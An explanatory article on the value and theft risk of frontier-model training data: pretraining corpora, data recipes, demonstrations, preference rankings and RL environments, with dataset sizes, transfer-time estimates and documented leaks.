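# Training datasets as trade secrets: pretraining corpora, human-written examples and preference rankings as targets of theft

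## What the training data of a frontier model consists of

Training data is the text, code and other recorded material from which large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, collect some of the data from the public internet, get some from business partners and users, and pay people to write or grade the rest. They keep most of it confidential. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much training data seems to fit that description, although courts apply a more exact test to each dataset.

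The companies describe their data only in general terms. OpenAI, for example, lists the sources for GPT-5.6 as publicly available internet material, information from third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on a 100-point scale of disclosure. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

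Actual dataset sizes have to come from a model whose makers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, did this with OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents the model's data stage by stage. OLMo 2 is now far behind the frontier, and Ai2 has moved on to Olmo 3, but OLMo 2 is still a convenient example because outsiders can rerun its training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes one rerun in which researchers took Ai2's saved copy of a small OLMo 2 model from the end of pretraining and repeated the later stages using the published files and settings.

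### The stages of training

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to bring the model's output closer to the target that the data supplies.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing, at least 90% of it for OLMo 2. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. OLMo 2's corpus holds 3.9 trillion tokens from about 3.1 billion documents. More than 95% of it comes from web pages, and the rest is computer code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text. The model learns to use language, picks up many facts and learns some programming. But it still only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

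Mid-training repeats the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text to repair weaknesses that pretraining leaves. Ai2 filtered its web pages again, more strictly, and added papers, question-and-answer threads, written instructions with responses, and synthetic mathematics (problems and solutions generated by other models). These repairs can take little data. When Walsh and colleagues trained a pretrained model on a short mixture with about 200 million tokens of mathematical data, its score on 200 grade-school word problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5%. Mid-training on ordinary pretraining text did not raise that score, so the gain came from the added data. The mixture included practice problems from the same benchmark, so the gain is probably larger than the general improvement in arithmetic.

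*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step in which the newer model trains on 50 or 100 billion tokens rich in long documents, after which it can handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. The team also included instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training, so mid-training is now less distinct from the later stages.

The remaining stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is shown prompts paired with good answers, called demonstrations, and learns to produce similar answers. For OLMo 2, Ai2 combined existing public collections with synthetic examples, for a total of about 939,000 prompts. After SFT, the model responds to requests in the expected form and follows instructions reasonably well.

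A preference ranking records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Training on these rankings makes a model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Some developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would. Ai2 mainly used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers. Preference training raised the average benchmark score of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 56.6 to 62.0. The largest change, from 11.5 to 38.3, was on a test that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

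In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a grader scores its attempts, so the data consists of tasks and a way to check the results. OLMo 2's 29,900 RL prompts are mostly mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with checkable constraints. Training on them raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.3 to 87.4 and its overall average by little more than a point. RL contributes much more to frontier models. OpenAI uses it to train its reasoning models to reason, and laboratories now buy training environments for agents. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) lists what a data vendor has to build for each environment: the software in which the agent acts, the tasks, and the verifiers that check whether the agent has completed them.

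### Records, recipe and instructions

The obvious targets are the documents, demonstrations, rankings and tasks themselves, stored in files that a training program can read. Whoever has the files can train on them at once. In the outside rerun of OLMo 2, for example, the researchers fed 576 published mid-training files to Ai2's own loading program in Ai2's order.

A data recipe is the set of choices that turns raw material into a training set: which sources to use, what to filter out, how to remove duplicates, and in what proportions and order to mix what is left. It may be worth stealing even when the raw material is public. In one experiment, Walsh and colleagues used a public collection of synthetic word problems whose answers were written as computer code. Training on a lightly annotated version brought the model's mathematics score from 28.5% to 25%, a difference of seven questions that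 may be noise. They then had another model rewrite the same collection in ordinary language, and training on the result brought the score to 65.5%. A rival who had the original collection but didn't know about the rewriting step would have had good reason to discard it.

The proportions of the data also matter, and developers still find them by trial. Ettinger and colleagues describe a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for Olmo 3 and a training mix of about 6 trillion, which repeats some of the pool and omits much of it. When Ai2 released a method for choosing such proportions in February 2026, it wrote that practitioners had little consensus on how to choose them. The information is also compact. Ai2's *olmix*, a published collection of data from its mixing experiments, is 12 megabytes, though every line in such a record comes from a model that somebody had to train and test.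 A rival who learns the outcome can skip the trials, including the unsuccessful ones.

There is some evidence that the leading laboratories attribute their improvements to these choices. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the model before it because of changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during RL.

The last and smallest target is the instructions and rubrics used by people who write demonstrations or rank answers. The instructions explain what a good answer contains, how to weigh a factual error against a helpful tone, and when to refuse. A rubric sets out such criteria for grading a particular answer or type of answer. For OLMo 2, the equivalent was a prompt asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it followed the instructions. Ai2 then averaged the ratings, took the highest-rated answer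 as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest. The document behind such a procedure can be a few pages long, and a rival who obtains it can commission new records of the same kind without copying any old ones. Wan and colleagues treat the instructions given to data workers as a separate disclosure item from the data's sources and size.

The instructions alone are probably much less useful to a rival than the finished data, because the rival would still have to recruit people, supervise them and discard their bad work. Dagher cites interviews by the research group Epoch AI with 18 practitioners, who described quality control at scale, rather than finding experts, as the main bottleneck.

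### What the owner loses

Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so the laboratory can still train its next model on schedule and may not notice for months that anyone else has the data. The laboratory loses its lead over rivals, because a competitor with the copy saves the time and money it would have spent to reach the same point.

Prices for training environments give a rough measure of what that lead is worth. According to Dagher, who argues for barring sales of such data to Chinese AI companies, an environment sold exclusively to one customer costs four to five times as much as one the vendor can also sell to others. The software and tasks are the same and should teach a model the same things. Part of the premium compensates the vendor for lost sales, but a buyer who pays it must value exclusivity at least that much. For these buyers, something like three quarters of the price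 goes on keeping the data from everyone else. A theft destroys the value of that exclusivity, though the owner can still train on the data.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the smaller, targeted datasets that developers use to improve particular skills. They argue that if a model's advantage comes from secret data, the advantage is only as safe as the data, and they show that some of that data can be extracted from the finished model.

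Someone who steals training data still has to pay the other costs of building a model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which they price at $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research that produced the training recipe, which had already been worked out on smaller models. A thief with both the data and the recipe avoids the cost of that research but still has to pay for the processors, so the theft is worth most to a competitor that already has computing power and skilled engineers.

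### Size and transfer time

The amount of data differs enormously between training stages. The table lists the OLMo 2 figures that Barbero and colleagues compile, along with the time needed to transfer each dataset at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many offices and some homes have.

| Stage | Data | Approximate size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.9 trillion tokens | 22.4 TB | 2 days |
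| Mid-training | 843 billion tokens | 5.14 TB | 11 hours |
| SFT | 939,000 samples | 5.2 GB | 40 seconds |
| Preference training | 378,000 samples | 4 GB (estimate) | half a minute |
| RL | 29,900 samples | under 0.2 GB (estimate) | a second or so |

The pretraining text is 22.4 trillion bytes, or 179 trillion bits, which takes just under 50 hours to transfer at a billion bits per second. The SFT set contains about 1.3 billion tokens. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 5.2 billion bytes, which take a little over 40 seconds. The pretraining files average closer to 6 bytes per token, and at that rate the SFT set would take about a minute. The estimate for preference data assumes records twice as long as the average SFT record, because each holds two answers. The estimate for RL data assumes records no longer than an SFT record. All the times assume that the files are uncompressed and the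 line carries nothing else.

The first two rows need qualification. Most of the pretraining text is public web material that a competitor could collect without stealing anything. The 5.14 TB of mid-training text is a pool from which Ai2 drew samples of 50 to 300 billion tokens, and nearly nine tenths of it is web text selected a second time. The mathematical part, which greatly improved the test scores, is about 46 GB and would take six minutes to transfer.

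A security team ought to notice a thief running a connection at full capacity for two days, but a 5 GB transfer takes seconds and looks much like a video download. That much data also fits on a cheap memory stick.

OLMo 2 shows the sizes of these datasets but little of the human labour that can go into them, because much of its SFT data is synthetic and GPT-4o judged its preference pairs. Commercial laboratories also use models for such work, but they pay for a great deal of expert time as well. Dagher gives the example of the data vendor Mercor, which had 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years of experience on average, spend five to ten days building simulated firms for training and testing AI agents. If each of them worked that long, the product took between 1,280 and 2,560 working days. Nobody wrote the web pages in a pretraining corpus to train a model, and programs filter them by the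 billion. The data that takes the most labour per record is also the easiest to carry away, because there is much less of it.

Secret commercial sets may be far larger than OLMo 2's. Walsh and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen 2.5, whose parameters anyone can download, report up to 18 trillion pretraining tokens, more than four times the size of OLMo 2's corpus. Post-training sets at the frontier have very likely grown as well, and a training environment includes working software and files that take up more space than a page of text. Even so, an SFT set would have to be almost 90 times the size of OLMo 2's, or about 450 GB, to take even an hour to copy over the same line.

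## Pretraining corpora: how they are built and what is secret in them

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus is public, so a laboratory's secrets are mainly which material it collected and how it processed that material. A compilation of public documents can still be a trade secret if it meets the legal test. Two recent reports describe in detail how such corpora are built. Ettinger and colleagues describe each step behind Dolma 3, the open corpus for Olmo 3. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a commercial reasoning model trained on 30 trillion tokens, and gives unusual detail about methods but much less about sources.

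### From web crawl to training set

Building a pretraining corpus starts with collecting web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes snapshots of the web that anyone can download, and the Olmo 3 team used 104 of them, containing 252.6 billion documents. Microsoft AI also uses Common Crawl but gets most of its web pages from its own crawler. According to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion pages, and 794 billion remained after the company removed unwanted sites. Microsoft AI also acquires data from other companies under confidentiality terms. It withholds the full list of datasets and providers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a public form for the EU market, describes even the most heavily crawled sites only by type, such as blogging platforms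 or news archives.

Web pages arrive as HTML, so a program has to separate the text from menus, adverts and footers. Free tools do most of this well enough. Microsoft AI found that many of them drop mathematics and code while keeping the surrounding prose, so it wrote separate extractors for valuable sites. It trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the cleaned text, because the results were better. Its general approach is now public, but the extractors and the list of sites they were written for are still secret.

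Filtering begins with simple rules about language, length, repetition and symbols, which cut the Olmo 3 web collection to 38.8 billion documents. The rules are common knowledge, but their settings have a large effect on how much text is kept. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined these settings in *CuraWeb* while building a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan. One standard rule discards a page when its alphabetic ratio falls below 0.8, which removes garbled pages but also pages full of formulas. The team lowered that limit to 0.26, relaxed two other rules, dropped five, and let pages about mathematics, science and code skip this stage. The new settings kept 34.2 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, whereas the standard ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

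Developers then judge the quality of the pages, following a pattern set by two open corpora from 2024. The DCLM (DataComp-LM) team trained a small, fast classifier to recognise good pages and, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), kept the top 10%. For FineWeb-Edu, the company Hugging Face had a language model grade sample pages from its larger FineWeb corpus for educational value. Other teams can easily copy such methods once they know them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese team repeated the FineWeb-Edu procedure with a different model, using the published prompt on the same 450,000 documents. Commercial laboratories rarely publish their grading prompts, labelled examples or cut-off scores.

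Much of the web is duplicated. Removing exact copies cut Dolma 3's web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut them to 9.8 billion. The team then deleted long passages that recur across pages. Microsoft AI also looks for pages built from one template and for documents that make the same points in different words, such as thousands of solutions to the same programming exercise. Even a developer that tries to publish everything can easily leave out details of this step. *SwaFlow* (2026), whose team reused Dolma 3, notes that the released data has repeated passages marked for removal but no explanation of how to remove them. The marked passages appear in 14.3% of the documents but make up only 1.63% of the text.

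The developer then decides how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix of 3 billion tokens, and fitted equations that predict test results from the mix. They needed about five models per category of text, so roughly 120 for the 24 topics into which they sorted the web. The resulting mix contains far more science and software text than the web does. When they tried it on models with a billion parameters, the average test result improved, although 13 of the 54 results got slightly worse.

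Microsoft AI did this on a much larger scale, with several thousand models of 760 million to 4 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). It scored every mix on nearly 40 private test sets and gave code half the total weight. The tests draw on Microsoft's own code, sessions between people and earlier models, and problems commissioned from vendors. A rival that obtained these tests could use them to tune its own corpus. Microsoft AI has published its proportions for seven broad categories, but not for the hundreds of sources within them.

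Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as Nvidia did for its open corpus Nemotron-CC. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests why this may help. In earlier experiments by the same research project, a model trained on a fact repeated 100 times in identical words often could not answer a question about it, but could after training on the fact in varied wording. But Microsoft AI allows no synthetic text in pretraining and tries to remove AI-written pages from its crawl. Ai2 reported negative results of a kind that is rarely published. It tested five synthetic parts of Nemotron-CC for Olmo 3's mid-training, kept the question-and-answer pairs, and rejected the other four because they did worse than ordinary text.

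The last decision is the order of the data, and developers generally keep the best material for the end. After pretraining its model on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft AI trained it on another 3.4 trillion, of which 55% was code and 35% science and mathematics, and then on 150 billion tokens with longer inputs. It limited further repetition of sources that the model already seemed to have memorized. For Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues compared 25 sources of mathematical text in 80 short training runs and used five of the sources.

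### How much the recipe matters

Several teams have compared corpora by training otherwise identical models on them, with the same number of parameters and training tokens. Nvidia used the largest models, and *Physics of Language Models* quotes its results. Li and colleagues compared five corpora. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) tested Darwin-CC, a corpus cleaned with strategies designed by an AI system, and *FLUX* (2026) tested a new corpus of the same name. Each team used its own benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

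| Test | Parameters | Training tokens | Average score by corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Nemotron-CC (high-quality part) 60.1, DCLM 57.0, FineWeb-Edu 53.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion | CuraWeb 48.1, DCLM 46.3, Nemotron-CC 45.7, Dolma 3 45.3, FineWeb-Edu 44.3 |
| *Data Darwinism Part II* | 3 billion | 500 billion | Darwin-CC 44.1, DCLM 42.4 |
| *FLUX* | 3 billion | 60 billion | FLUX 51.9, DCLM 50.5, FineWeb 48.8 |

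The gap between best and worst ranges from under 2 points to almost 7. These are large differences for the field. The gap of almost 7 points, in Nvidia's runs, exceeds the gain from the new model design that *Physics of Language Models* proposes. Differences on individual tests can be larger than these averages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, the models in the Meituan test scored from 28.0% with FineWeb-Edu to 47.2% with CuraWeb. CuraWeb's advantage over DCLM remained when the team extended training to a trillion tokens.

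However, every winner in the table is the corpus of the team that ran the test, and a team has many chances to adjust its own data to its own benchmarks. The rankings also don't fully agree. Nemotron-CC beats DCLM by 3 points in Nvidia's test but loses by half a point in Meituan's. DCLM, now more than two years old, comes within about 3 points of the winner in every test. Treating the largest gap as typical would overstate the value of secrecy. At these sizes, a careful recipe seems to be worth a few points over a good public one.

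Results from small models may also fail to predict how large ones will perform. Microsoft AI trained two models from an earlier generation, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the proportions of the sources. One mix was about half code, and the other leaned heavily towards science and mathematics. Small models had scored better on a science test with the science-heavy mix, and the large models showed the same pattern early in training. About halfway through, the code-heavy model overtook the other. The company suspects the cause was two science sources containing good but repetitive text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the code-heavy one.

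*Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that one small experiment, a run with a billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens, takes eight Nvidia H100 processors about 48 hours. That costs under $800 at Ai2's assumed rate of $2 per processor-hour. Each of Microsoft AI's two large runs would cost very roughly $5 million, based on scaling up Olmo 3's pretraining bill by parameters and tokens. The results most worth stealing are probably those from large runs, because a rival can repeat published small experiments for little money, but few companies can afford a large run just to learn that a mix was wrong.

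### What a rival could rebuild

Microsoft AI's published totals show where an open collection already matches a commercial one. Microsoft AI and the open collection's team count tokens and sort documents differently, so only large gaps between their totals are meaningful.

| Source | Microsoft AI, unique tokens | Share of Microsoft AI's training | Dolma 3 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 54.6% | 0.14 trillion |
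| Science and technology | 2.2 trillion | 15.8% | within web text and PDFs |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 5.4% | 0.06 trillion |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 3.1% | no separate category |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 4.7% | 0.97 trillion |
| Web text | 8.1 trillion | 14.9% | 8.1 trillion |
| Other languages | 8.1 trillion | 1.6% | none (English only) |

Ordinary web text is the easiest part to replace. A rival could use Dolma 3 or RedPajama-v2, which *UltraX* (2026) puts at about 30 trillion tokens. Repeating a private crawl of a trillion pages would be harder. Microsoft's crawler collects pages for Bing search as well as for training, so sites have more reason to admit it than to admit a newcomer's. Access is also shrinking. Willison notes that Reddit decided in 2025 to block most of the Internet Archive's copying after catching AI companies taking Reddit posts from the archive. A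 rival may be unable to collect some older pages again at any price.

The gap in code is wide because Dolma 3 contains only a strict selection of educational code. A determined rival could close much of it, since Microsoft AI's code comes from public GitHub repositories. A company with money can often buy the same licensed archives, or similar ones, unless the seller has promised exclusivity. It has to find out who is selling them, and a stolen list of suppliers would help.

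Collecting books takes time as well as money. Willison describes how the news site 404 Media had a bookseller hide a tracking tag in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books, and the tag led to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon workers wrote in online forums that the building cuts up and scans books in large volumes. Anthropic has bought and scanned millions of books. There is no easy substitute, because Google, which scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, doesn't give unrestricted bulk access even to those it considers out of copyright (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*). Someone who stole the finished scans would skip the buying, cutting and scanning. The text is also small enough to copy quickly. At about 4.5 bytes per token, the average for Dolma 3's web pages, Microsoft AI's entire stock of books and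 journals comes to some 2.7 terabytes, which would take six hours to transfer on a 1-gigabit line.

Records of users' conversations and coding sessions are harder still to replace, since a rival would first need the users. Microsoft uses conversations from its consumer Copilot assistant in post-training unless the user has opted out. Its pretraining corpus excludes private customer data except where users have opted in or an agreement covers the use. Public GitHub histories can partly replace logs of code editing. They record the changes a programmer submitted but omit most of the exchange with an assistant that led to them.

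Synthetic text is easy to rebuild for anyone who knows how it was made. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath and SwallowCode, public collections that a language model had rewritten, but the licences were too restrictive, so they repeated the published procedures with other models. Their mathematics set raised the score on a hard mathematics test by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original, although it was also larger. With 5 billion tokens of each, their code set raised a programming score by 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the original. With 12.5 billion tokens, the gain from their code set reached 13.5 points. A thief who had only the prompts might therefore get all of the original's benefit or only half of it.

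### What a thief could carry

The full corpus is difficult to steal because of its size. Dolma 3's cleaned web pages occupy 36.5 terabytes before compression, which would take more than three days to copy at 1 gigabit per second. If the 794 billion pages in Microsoft AI's crawl held as much text each as Dolma 3's do, they would total about 3 petabytes and take nine months to copy at the same speed. A thief could send drives by post or copy from one cloud account to another, which is much faster, but moving this much data ought to attract attention.

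The recipe for a corpus is much smaller than the corpus itself. A mixture table for several hundred sources fits in a spreadsheet. The filter settings that nearly tripled the number of documents kept for CuraWeb fit on one page, and a rewriting prompt is often shorter. Even the model that Li and colleagues trained to grade their pages has only 300 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 600 megabytes and can be copied in about five seconds. Engineers who work on a corpus need such files every day and can remember much of what is in them. Outsiders may also be able to estimate the mixture from a model trained on the corpus.

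In the best-known leak of this kind, Drop Site News' *LEAKED* (August 2025) published a list of about 100,000 sites and network addresses that, according to whistleblowers, Meta had scraped to train its models. They said the list came from a query on an internal Meta database. They also said Meta had scraped about 6 million sites in all, sometimes ignoring robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a site. A Meta spokesman called the list "bogus", but Capital Brief (2025) reported that Meta did not rule out having trained on the Australian news sites named in it. The list's authenticity rests on the word of the whistleblowers and the outlet that published it.

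If the list is real, a single database query was enough to export it. It would have been only moderately useful to a competitor, because it has no weights or quality scores and many of the addresses belong to content delivery networks that host other companies' pages. It was much more useful to publishers who wanted to know whether Meta had taken their work.

### Open corpora and the second motive for secrecy

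One could argue that this secrecy protects very little. Anyone can download DCLM, Dolma 3 or Nemotron-CC, and the measured differences between good corpora are a few points. *Data Darwinism Part II* found that AI systems can now design cleaning strategies that beat DCLM, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that searches for a good data mix automatically. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduced 8 terabytes of openly licensed text and found that models with 7 billion parameters did about as well when trained on it as on an equal amount of unlicensed text.

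The objection is largely right for a company that only needs a respectable model, but open data looks weaker when finished models are compared. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model against Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size with undisclosed data. Olmo 3 came close in mathematics (61.9 against 64.7) and was well ahead at answering questions in its own words (79.8 against 68.5), but it was behind in code (39.7 against 48.3) and on multiple-choice science questions (74.5 against 82.2). Qwen 2.5 was already more than a year old by then. It may also have trained on more than three times as many tokens, so data quality probably explains only part of the gap.

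Nobody outside the leading laboratories can train frontier-sized models on both an open corpus and a secret one to see which gives the better result. Microsoft AI chose to use no open training datasets and processed all its data itself. This suggests that it expected a better result, though it also wanted control over the legal status of its sources and feared that public datasets contain the answers to benchmark questions.

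Secrecy is also weak evidence of commercial value, because laboratories have another reason for it. If they disclose their sources, the people whose material they used might sue. Baack and colleagues write that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason to disclose less, and contrast today's practice with that of Google and Meta, which were more open about the data for T5 and the first LLaMA. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, add that permission under copyright law may not be enough. Many sites forbid scraping or AI training in their terms of use, and a claim for breach of contract may survive even if a court finds that the copying was fair use.

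Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Willison points out that the maximum penalty was $150,000 a book, or $75 billion in total. Anthropic said it had not used those copies to train its commercial models, so even material that never reaches a finished corpus can be expensive if the developer is found to have it.

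Legal caution may already affect which sites appear on such lists. The New York Times, which has gone to court over AI training, is missing from the alleged Meta list. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes a Business Insider report on a leaked spreadsheet that the data vendor Surge AI made for people fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to the report, the spreadsheet listed the Times as a forbidden source. Anthropic said the vendor wrote the document without its involvement.

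Companies' disclosures give some indication of which motive is stronger. Microsoft AI explains its filters and gives the broad proportions of its data, which would help a competitor, but withholds the names of datasets and suppliers, which would help a plaintiff at least as much as a competitor. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab went further and released a model's parameters for anyone to use. The model was trained on 45 trillion tokens, but Willison found almost nothing of interest in its data documentation, which mentions public internet content, public data repositories and unnamed third parties. A company that gives away its model has less of a lead to protect, so fear of lawsuits and promises to suppliers probably explain much of what the documentation leaves out.

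## Human-written examples and training environments

A rival can collect or buy much of a pretraining corpus, but most demonstrations and practice tasks for agents exist because a laboratory paid lawyers, doctors, engineers or other experts to make them. Laboratories publish little about how they commission this work, so most public accounts come from industry analysts and vendors, and the vendors have a commercial interest.

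### Ordering a set of demonstrations

A laboratory orders human-written examples when it finds something its model does badly. If tests show that the model overlooks exceptions in loan agreements, for instance, the laboratory writes a specification that sets out the kinds of question it wants, what a good answer contains, how difficult the examples should be and how many it will buy.

That document would show a rival where the model is weak. In Epoch AI's study of 18 practitioners, Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential as one reason laboratories do some of this work themselves. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI has its own contractor platform, Feather, and is building an in-house team to rely less on vendors.

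If the laboratory uses a vendor, the vendor recruits the experts. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor, the vendor he runs, has a network of more than five million people. For the loan agreements, a finance lawyer might invent an agreement, then write a question a client would ask about it and the answer, or correct a model's draft answer.

Other experts then review the work, partly to check whether the contractor wrote the answer. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to be sure contractors aren't just using language models. If they are, the laboratory pays expert rates for text it could have generated itself.

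Some errors survive careful review. Mercor's researchers put a set of 480 office tasks through several rounds of review, then had experts who had not seen the tasks work through 96 of them from scratch. Of those 96 tasks, 10% had a minor fault in the prompt, the grading criteria or the labels (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*).

Finally, the laboratory trains a model on the batch and tests it. Dagher says laboratories then ask the vendor for more data to address what the model still can't do. Someone who steals a batch gets data shaped by earlier rounds of testing, but not the test results that will shape the next batch.

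### What SFT does with a demonstration

SFT changes the model's parameters to make the expert's answer more probable. For a prompt *q* and an answer made up of *n* tokens, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(a_1 \mid q) + \log P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\big]$$

Here *a* with a subscript is the answer token at that position, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer given the prompt. Training lowers the average loss over all the demonstrations. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

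Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1, and the loss is about 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires only pairs of prompts and answers, so a thief who copies a file of demonstrations can use it with ordinary training software, without a grader or a simulated office. One company founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT than in reinforcement learning (RL), because they can easily add demonstrations to a training mix, whereas large-scale RL is hard to set up. These laboratories would also gain the most from a leader's data.

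### How few examples are enough

Developers have known for some years that a small set of examples can greatly change how a model behaves. In 2022 OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations to begin training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2023 a team led by Meta made a capable assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The team concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs few demonstrations to learn how to present it.

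More recent work reports similar results for reasoning, where each demonstration contains a long chain of steps before the final answer. *DGPO* (2026) cites the LIMO project, in which 817 curated examples brought substantial gains. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), finds that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that adding more can hurt performance.

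*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how a developer should use a fixed amount of training. Each of three small models had 51,200 training steps, with one example per step, so it could see 51,200 different examples once or a smaller set many times. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on two years of a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

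| Different examples | Times repeated | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

All three models did much better when trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples than when trained once on 51,200. For Olmo3-7B, 400 examples worked as well as 3,200, but the two Qwen models did clearly worse with only 400. Part of the gain comes from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers after one pass through the large set, but about 89% after 32 passes through a smaller one.

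Sets of this size are easy to copy. The team removed examples longer than 10,000 tokens, so a set of 3,200 holds at most 32 million tokens, or about 130 megabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about a second, and a set of 400 would fit in an email attachment. Each training run took at most 24 hours on one H100 processor, which would cost less than $50 at $2 an hour.

It is less clear that such a set is worth stealing. The examples in this experiment came from other models, and the base models and data are public. The content of the examples also seems to matter less than one would expect. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on the 2024 mathematics competition when the team trained it only on attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on correct attempts. Yu and colleagues also cite a result in which ten examples with corrupted content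 substantially improved a model's reasoning.

Researchers disagree about what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model. Some think the model already has the ability and SFT mainly teaches it to lay out its reasoning in a useful form. If so, one well-made set of examples is about as good as another, and a thief gains little over using public data. Others find that models solve new problems after SFT, or combine simple skills they learned from demonstrations to solve harder ones. In that case, the content of the examples matters.

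Most of this research concerns mathematics and similar problems with definite answers. A specialist's demonstration may also contain conventions and judgements that were absent from the base model's training data, which would be harder to replace. The small numbers are also a poor guide to how many examples a laboratory owns. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out mathematical reasoning, but a general assistant has to do many kinds of work, and Kopiczko and colleagues note that current post-training can use millions of examples. A thief who takes only a small set would probably gain the most from one that teaches a valuable skill their own model lacks.

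### What a training environment contains

Demonstrations teach a model to imitate finished answers, while a training environment lets it practise. Barber and Denain define the environment as the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with everything that determines what those actions do. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. Foody divides the product into apps, worlds and tasks in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

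The apps are working copies of programs such as Slack, Salesforce or Microsoft 365. A world is the material inside them, including the emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and slides of an invented project. To build the 33 worlds of APEX-Agents, Mercor assigned teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers the roles they would have on a real project, and one expert played the customer. The files they wrote for each other became the contents of the world. Each world has an average of 166 files and nine applications.

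For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a benchmark of customer-support tasks for a bank, a car insurer, a hotel and other businesses. The benchmark's grader compares the company's records at the end of the attempt with a hidden correct version, so an agent fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in the wrong form. Work such as a legal memo has no single correct text, so experts write a rubric and a language model applies it.

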